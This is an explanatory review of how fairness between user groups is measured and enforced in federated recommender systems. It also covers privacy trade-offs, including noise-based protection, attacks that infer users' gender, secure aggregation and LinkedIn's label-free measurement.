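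Much of the difference between the film groups is also due to chance. The standard deviation of NDCG@10 between individuals was 0.330, so chance would move the average of a 31-person group by about 0.330/√31 = 0.059. That is close to the standard deviation between the 12 groups, which was 0.055. Rampisela and colleagues also report the F statistic, which compares variation between groups with variation inside them and is around 1 when the groups don't really differ. It was 0.47 for films and 2.2 for music, so there is more reason to believe that the music groups really differ. They found that fairness worsened as they used more attributes to form groups, but some of this would happen anyway because the groups get smaller.

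### When unequal scores are not unfair

Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Individual User Fairness with User Similarity and Effectiveness Disparity* that some differences in scores are acceptable. They see little sense in expecting the same score for someone who has barely used a service, or whose tastes are so specific that few items suit them, as for someone who watches only popular films.

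Their measure, pairwise user unfairness (PUF), compares every pair of users and weights the difference in their scores by how similar their histories are. If two users score 0.5 and 0.2, the pair contributes 0.27 when their similarity is 0.9 and 0.03 when it is 0.1.

The same weighting could hide a gender gap. If women's histories differ from men's, the measure discounts the difference in recommendation quality between them, even when it arises because the shared embeddings fit men's tastes better. The measure can also give poor recommendations a good score. On data from a video service, the recommender with the lowest NDCG@10 (0.009, against 0.038 for the best) had the fairest PUF score. When almost all users get poor lists, quality varies little between them.

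### What recorded choices leave out

Rampisela's doctoral thesis, *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, studied more than 29 fairness measures, many of them for items rather than users. It advises researchers to find out a measure's best and worst possible values and the values it takes in practice. When two measures both run from 0 to 1, one can score a set of systems between 0 and 0.04 while the other scores the same systems between 0.6 and 1, so the systems look almost perfectly fair on the first and quite unfair on the second. Some measures are therefore better for comparing systems than for judging one system alone. The thesis also recommends measuring fairness and recommendation quality separately, because the item measures it tested that combine the two were often insensitive to changes in either.

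All these measures rely on stored choices, which are incomplete. A film that a user would have loved but never rated counts as a miss, so a list of ten films she would enjoy scores 0 if the one hidden film isn't among them. If one group records fewer of the things it likes, its scores will be further below the true quality of its recommendations, and equalising the scores would give that group better recommendations than the other. Scores can also be too high. Ding and colleagues count any rating as a positive choice, so recommending a film that the user gave one star counts as a success.

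The user data also limit the conclusions. MovieLens has old ratings, records only two genders and includes few minors. Rampisela and colleagues removed the minors from their film and music data to avoid processing children's information. Their job data group applicants by degree, field of study and experience, so the results don't show whether a job recommender serves women worse than men.

### Evidence from live users

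Researchers running a live trial can record what people do with recommendations and ask whether they liked them. Slokom and Bellogin did both in their 2026 deployment, in which 22 participants saw 1,867 recommendations, but they did not report results by gender, age or activity.

Even its main comparison is uncertain. Participants clicked on 65.4% of recommendations chosen for their personal tastes and 62.1% of those from a mode that mixed in other genres. If each mode supplied half of the recommendations, the standard error of this 3.3-point difference is at least 2.2 percentage points, so the difference is at most 1.5 standard errors. The uncertainty is probably larger, because the clicks came from only 22 people and one person's clicks tend to resemble each other.

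A gap between groups would be far harder to detect. In a test with one hidden film per person, the HR@10 gap between 11 men and 11 women would have a standard error of 0.21, about five times the widest gap that Ding and colleagues found on MovieLens-1M. For a gap as wide as theirs to equal two standard errors, the test would need about 2,100 people, nearly a hundred times as many as took part. A live trial gathers many clicks from each person, which makes each score less subject to chance, but 11 people are still a poor sample for judging how a service treats women or men in general.

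## Can groups be equalised without revealing who is in them?

The equal-performance penalty works only if each device has the model's average performance for each group. Someone has to combine many users' scores by group to compute those averages, but gender and age are often what users want to hide. Even if users' histories stay on their devices, the other data the devices send can leak private information. *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender System* (2025) cites research into how federated recommenders expose sensitive user attributes.

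Liu and colleagues call this an intrinsic conflict between fairness and federated learning. Their method relies on the penalty using only group averages, so the server can tolerate large errors in each person's numbers if those errors cancel out when summed over enough people.

### Four noisy numbers

F2MF adds random noise to the four group numbers that each device uploads, a quality score and a headcount for each group $g$:

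$$\text{score}_g = m_g F(u) + a_g + b_{g,t} \qquad\qquad \text{count}_g = m_g + c_g$$

Here $m_g$ is 1 if the user belongs to group $g$ and 0 otherwise, and $F(u)$ is the user's quality score. The device draws $a_g$ and $c_g$ once and keeps them throughout training, but it draws a new $b_{g,t}$ in each round $t$. All the noise comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$.

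The fixed noise stays the same in every round, so the server can't average it away. If a device drew all its noise afresh, the server could average 100 uploads from the same person and shrink the noise to a tenth. The per-round noise hides changes over time. With fixed noise alone, a man's score for the men's group would change as the model improved while his score for the women's group stayed exactly the same, which would reveal his group. The headcounts never change, so they need only fixed noise.

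The per-round noise makes such changes harder to see, but the server can reduce it by averaging over many rounds. Suppose a man's loss averages 0.69 over the first 100 rounds and 0.30 over the last 100. If the server subtracts one average from the other, his fixed noise cancels and his men's score shows a change of 0.39. The per-round noise leaves an error of only about 0.14$\sigma$, which would shrink further with more rounds.

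### Two limits that leave no room

Liu and colleagues derive a lower limit on the noise from a simple attack, in which the server guesses that a user belongs to the group with the larger number. A user's true headcounts differ by 1, and the noise in the difference has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2\sigma$. The guess is therefore right with probability $\Phi(1/(\sqrt2\sigma))$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $x$. Keeping this probability to at most $0.5+\delta_1$ requires:

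$$\sigma \ge \frac{1}{\sqrt2\,\Phi^{-1}(0.5+\delta_1)}$$

The upper limit keeps the averages usable. Over $N$ users, the average noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt N$. Liu and colleagues want at most a probability $\delta_2$ that the noise changes the true average $X$ by more than a fraction $H$. Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution, guarantees this if:

$$\sigma \le H X\sqrt{N\delta_2}$$

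Ding and colleagues attribute the values $\delta_1$ = 0.1 and $H$ = $\delta_2$ = 0.01 to F2MF and set $X$ to 1. The server's guess may then be right at most 60% of the time, and the noise must stay within 1% of the true average in 99% of cases. The lower limit on the noise is 2.8, but the upper limit is about 0.08 with the 6,022 MovieLens-1M users that Liu and colleagues kept. No amount of noise satisfies both limits until the service has about 7.8 million users.

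The upper limit is stricter than necessary, because Chebyshev's inequality does not use the fact that the noise is normally distributed. An exact calculation allows a $\sigma$ of 0.30 for 6,022 users, and the two limits then meet at about 520,000 users. But 1 is too high a value for $X$, which is an average over all users, including those who send a 0. For the women's headcount, $X$ is 0.28. With both corrections, the limits meet at about 6.5 million users. For a group that makes up 4% of users, as minors do in MovieLens-1M, they meet at more than 300 million users.

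A small service could still put privacy first and set $\sigma$ to 2.8. On MovieLens-1M, the error in the estimated gap between men's and women's losses would then have a standard deviation of about 0.21, about twice the gap of 0.10 in the earlier example. With $\rho$ = 1, the devices use the estimate only to tell which group is ahead, but it would point to the wrong group about a third of the time. Much of the noise stays the same from round to round, so the devices could slow down the wrong group for many rounds in a row.

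### Counting each user as 10,000

Liu and colleagues made up for their small dataset by treating each of its 6,022 users as 10,000 people, for a total of 60.22 million. If each simulated person adds noise with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 1.0, the average noise of 10,000 people has a standard deviation of 1/√10,000 = 0.01, so they added noise at that level for each real user. F2MF was then as accurate as a version without noise, but the noise disturbed its control of the gaps between the five age groups.

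This is a reasonable test of how noise would affect the averages of a service with 60 million users. It doesn't test privacy, because a headcount of 1 with an error of 0.01 is easy to tell from a headcount of 0. Even the imaginary users would have too little protection, because at a $\sigma$ of 1.0 the simple guess is right 76% of the time, well above the 60% target. Liu and colleagues could have simulated stronger noise, since the limits allow any $\sigma$ from 2.8 to 7.8 with 60.22 million users.

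### Reading gender from the headcounts

Ding and colleagues tried to infer users' gender directly from the headcounts. In their attack, the server labels a user as a man if the men's headcount is above $3\sigma$ or the women's is below $1-3\sigma$, and it swaps the two headcounts to find women. They tested the attack on 6,022 users at several noise levels, starting with 0.07, which they say is the maximum F2MF permits.

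| Noise ($\sigma$) | Users the rule labelled | Labels that were right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 6,022 | 99.90% |
| 0.2 | 6,020 | 99.83% |
| 0.8 | 474 | 96.62% |
| 1.0 | 286 | 94.41% |

The attack succeeds with a noise standard deviation of 0.07 because the true headcounts, 0 and 1, are 14 standard deviations apart. The six mistakes come from the attack's decision rule rather than the noise, and a server that compared each user's two headcounts would almost certainly have made none. F2PGNN protects its headcounts in the same way, so it has the same weakness.

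With the constants Ding and colleagues quote, F2MF's lower limit on the noise is 2.8, well above any noise they tested. Their experiments therefore don't directly test their conclusion that this limit is too weak to protect users. At 2.8, their rule would label only about 1% of users, and about three quarters of those labels would be correct. The attack does show that noise weak enough for accurate averages doesn't protect 6,022 people.

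### What the alternatives require

Other methods avoid the conflict between the two limits, but each has its own requirements and leaks.

| Approach | What it requires | What the server can still learn |
|---|---|---|
| Noise on each upload | Millions of users | Everyone's group, if the noise is too weak |
| Secure aggregation | Masks that the server can't obtain | Each group's totals and headcount |
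| Labelled sample on the server | Ratings and group labels for some people | The groups of the people in the sample |
| Volunteers | Enough users willing to share | The volunteers' groups |
| Guessing | Histories, or names and addresses | A guess about each user, unless encryption hides it |

Noise on uploads, secure aggregation and volunteering also require the device to have a record of its user's group. A phone has no record of its owner's gender unless the owner enters it, and nobody checks whether the entry is correct.

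### Secure aggregation

Ding and colleagues protect PPOA's uploads, which use the orthogonal encoding described earlier, with masks that cancel. Suppose three devices want to count the women among their users, and their true numbers are 0, 0 and 1. Each pair of devices shares a random number, which one of them adds and the other subtracts. If the numbers are 37 for the first and second devices, 12 for the first and third, and 85 for the second and third, the uploads are:

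- **First device:** 0 + 37 + 12 = 49
- **Second device:** 0 − 37 + 85 = 48
- **Third device:** 1 − 12 − 85 = −96

The server adds up the uploads and gets 1, the number of women, but no single upload reveals anyone's gender. If the third phone loses its connection, the sum is a meaningless 97, so a practical protocol also needs a way to correct for missing masks.

In PPOA, a trusted third party generates the masks to reduce the computation on users' devices. The third party sees neither the users' genders nor their model updates, but if it gave the masks to the server, the server could remove them and read everyone's gender. The extra computation takes less than one second per user, even on the dataset with the most items.

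The server still learns each group's totals, because the vectors that separate men from women are public. If only one woman takes part in a round, the women's total is her upload, although the server can't tell which device sent it. Exact headcounts can also reveal a user's gender when the participants vary. If one device drops out and the number of women falls from 1,709 to 1,708, its user is a woman. Usually many devices change at once, but the server still learns exactly how many women are in a known set of people each round. After about 6,040 rounds with different random participants, it would have as many equations as MovieLens-1M has users, and could work out everyone's gender. Counting each group only once would prevent this.

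Ding and colleagues write that secure aggregation makes existing fairness constraints impossible to enforce, because masked updates look random to the server. But in F2MF the devices apply the gradient scale themselves, and the server needs only the totals of the four numbers. Masking those numbers would give exact group averages without noise, so the fairness penalty doesn't depend on F2MF's weak privacy protection.

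*Privacy-preserving and fairness-aware secure aggregation in federated learning* (El Bacha, Akram and colleagues, 2026) uses masked counts in a similar way. In its system, SaFer-FL, each device counts its user's ratings by gender and by whether the user liked the film (rated it above three stars), and sends these counts once, before training. The server learns only the totals and uses them to give more weight to ratings from underrepresented combinations.

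They tested it on 75 MovieLens-1M users, about 32% of them women, with a simple model that predicts whether a user will like a film. One measure of the gap, the difference between men and women in the share of films they liked that the model predicts correctly, fell from 0.091 to 0.0003, while accuracy fell only from 62.4% to 62.0%. The sample is too small to take the 0.0003 literally. If these users rated as many films as the average user, the standard error of the gap would be about 0.03. Predicting that everyone likes every film would also close the gap, with an accuracy of about 58%.

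El Bacha and colleagues also have each device add a tiny share of random noise before masking its model update, so that the shares add up to exactly the noise the total needs. With a privacy budget of 1, noise of this kind would put a headcount off by about 1.4 people, compared with about 218 for F2MF's noise at a $\sigma$ of 2.8 on MovieLens-1M. But one device's share hides almost nothing alone, so users would have to rely on the masks for privacy.

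Accurate group statistics can also help attackers. Bendoukha, Demirag and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Privacy-preserving and Fairness-aware Federated Learning Framework*, studied federated classifiers whose clients report how fairly their local models treat different groups. They used these reports to infer whether a given record was in a client's training data. With unbalanced data, their attack was about 20% more accurate than the best earlier one. They also cite studies in which privacy attacks succeeded about 20% more often against minority groups. To protect the reports, they encrypt them so that the server can use them without reading them, which added about 5% to the computation. Their clients hold many people's records, so the risk may differ when each client is one person.

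### A labelled sample on the server

RS-FairFRS needs group labels only for the people in the server's own dataset. It trains a fair set of item embeddings on the server and pulls each device's item embeddings towards that set. Kaur and colleagues argue that the pull is necessary because a fair shared model can become unfair again once each device trains on its own user's ratings. The pull is the same for everyone, unlike the gradient scale in F2MF, which depends on the user's group, so the device doesn't need the user's group label.

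The server can correct only the gap it measures in its own sample. If the people in the sample have different tastes from current users, the correction may not suit current users. Small groups are a particular problem, because a 20% sample of MovieLens-100K would contain only about 11 minors. Kaur and colleagues suggest that companies could use older public data, such as the Netflix challenge ratings, but that data doesn't include gender or age.

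People who take part in training are not fully protected either, because their devices send the server individual updates that the made-up ratings only partly disguise. Secure aggregation could hide these updates, since the server uses only their average.

### Asking volunteers

Liu and colleagues also propose F3MF, a version of F2MF for services where most users are willing to share their group. These users upload their numbers without noise, and the server leaves everyone else out of the averages. In their tests, F3MF was about as accurate as F2MF. They assume that few users refuse and that refusing is unrelated to a user's group or recommendation quality, but they also say that people often hide their group because they fear unfair treatment.

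With $\rho = 1$, the averages can be quite biased without changing the result. Suppose the average loss is 0.50 for men, 0.52 for the 500 women who volunteer and 0.64 for the other 1,209 women. The measured gap is 0.02 and the true gap is about 0.10, but the penalty is the same for both because women have the higher loss in each case. A device whose user declines to share can still apply the right scale, since it knows its user's group and receives both averages. The method fails if the volunteers' loss is so low that women wrongly appear to be better served than men.

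Volunteers can also be scarce. Osoba, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* that about 6% of LinkedIn's US members have given their race or ethnicity in a voluntary survey, and that these members differ systematically from the rest. When the team tried to correct for this statistically, the estimates showed the right direction of bias, but its size was hard to estimate accurately.

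### Guessing the group

A service could instead infer each user's group from their behaviour. Xin, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Recommendation Fairness without Sensitive Attributes Using Multi-Persona LLMs*, asked a language model to guess users' gender from their histories while playing several characters, and took a majority vote. On MovieLens-1M, the vote was right for 76% of users, compared with 57% to 59% for three clustering methods.

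Always guessing "man" would be right for 72% of MovieLens-1M users and would match the vote's F1 score of 0.835. The vote's guesses therefore add little on these measures, and a service that used them as labels would put many users in the wrong group.

User embeddings may reveal more. Xin and colleagues trained a model to predict gender from the embeddings of ordinary matrix factorisation. Given a random man and a random woman, it would rank the man as more likely to be male about 72% of the time, against 50% by chance. Most federated recommenders keep these embeddings on the device, but F2PGNN uploads them, so adding more noise to its headcounts would not fully hide a user's gender.

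Xin and colleagues use their guesses to remove signs of gender from the embeddings, which lowered the attacker's figure to about 60% and barely changed accuracy. They aim for recommendations that don't depend on gender, which doesn't guarantee that men and women get equally good ones. A service that guesses gender this way also records something its users may have chosen not to disclose.

### Measuring a gap without labels

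LinkedIn measures gaps between racial and ethnic groups without assigning any member to a group. Osoba and colleagues describe the system, PPRE, which estimates the probability that a member belongs to each of six groups from their surname and location, using US census tables. It also uses the survey answers, after randomly changing about 5% of them. Each member then counts partly towards every group:

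$$\text{score}_j = \frac{\sum_i P_{ij}\,v_i}{\sum_i P_{ij}}$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is the probability that member $i$ belongs to group $j$, and $v_i$ is the quality of their recommendations, such as NDCG. Two teams within the company compute the scores together:

1. A testing team holds the probabilities, and a product team holds the quality scores. Both encrypt the member identifiers so that they can match records without seeing whose they are.
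2. The product team encrypts the quality scores in a form that lets the testers multiply them by the probabilities and add them up without reading them.
3. The testers multiply each group's two totals by the same random number and return them. The product team decrypts them and divides one by the other, which cancels the random number.

Neither team sees a member's identity, probabilities and quality score together. In a test on 40,000 artificial queries with known answers, the encrypted calculation was accurate to within 0.0003. Testing and debugging such a system cost at least ten times as much as for a comparable system run by one team.

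For one of LinkedIn's recommenders, the 96% confidence intervals for NDCG overlapped across all six groups, so the team classified its bias as low. This test is lenient because the scores of two groups with equally wide intervals must differ by about 2.9 standard errors before the intervals separate, compared with the usual threshold of about two.

Uncertain probabilities also make a gap look smaller. Suppose two equally large groups have average NDCGs of 0.40 and 0.30. Surname and location split the members into two halves, one with 70% of its members from the first group and the other with 30%. If quality depends only on the group, the halves average 0.37 and 0.33. Weighting by these probabilities gives the two groups scores of 0.358 and 0.342, so a gap of 0.10 appears as 0.016. Osoba and colleagues acknowledge that uncertain estimates push measured gaps towards zero, and that their confidence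 intervals don't include this error.

PPRE also depends on US census categories and leaves out members in some states because of local privacy laws. A federated recommender could avoid both restrictions if each device reported its user's group and score through secure aggregation. Users would first have to enter their group on their phones, and judging by LinkedIn's 6%, many might not.
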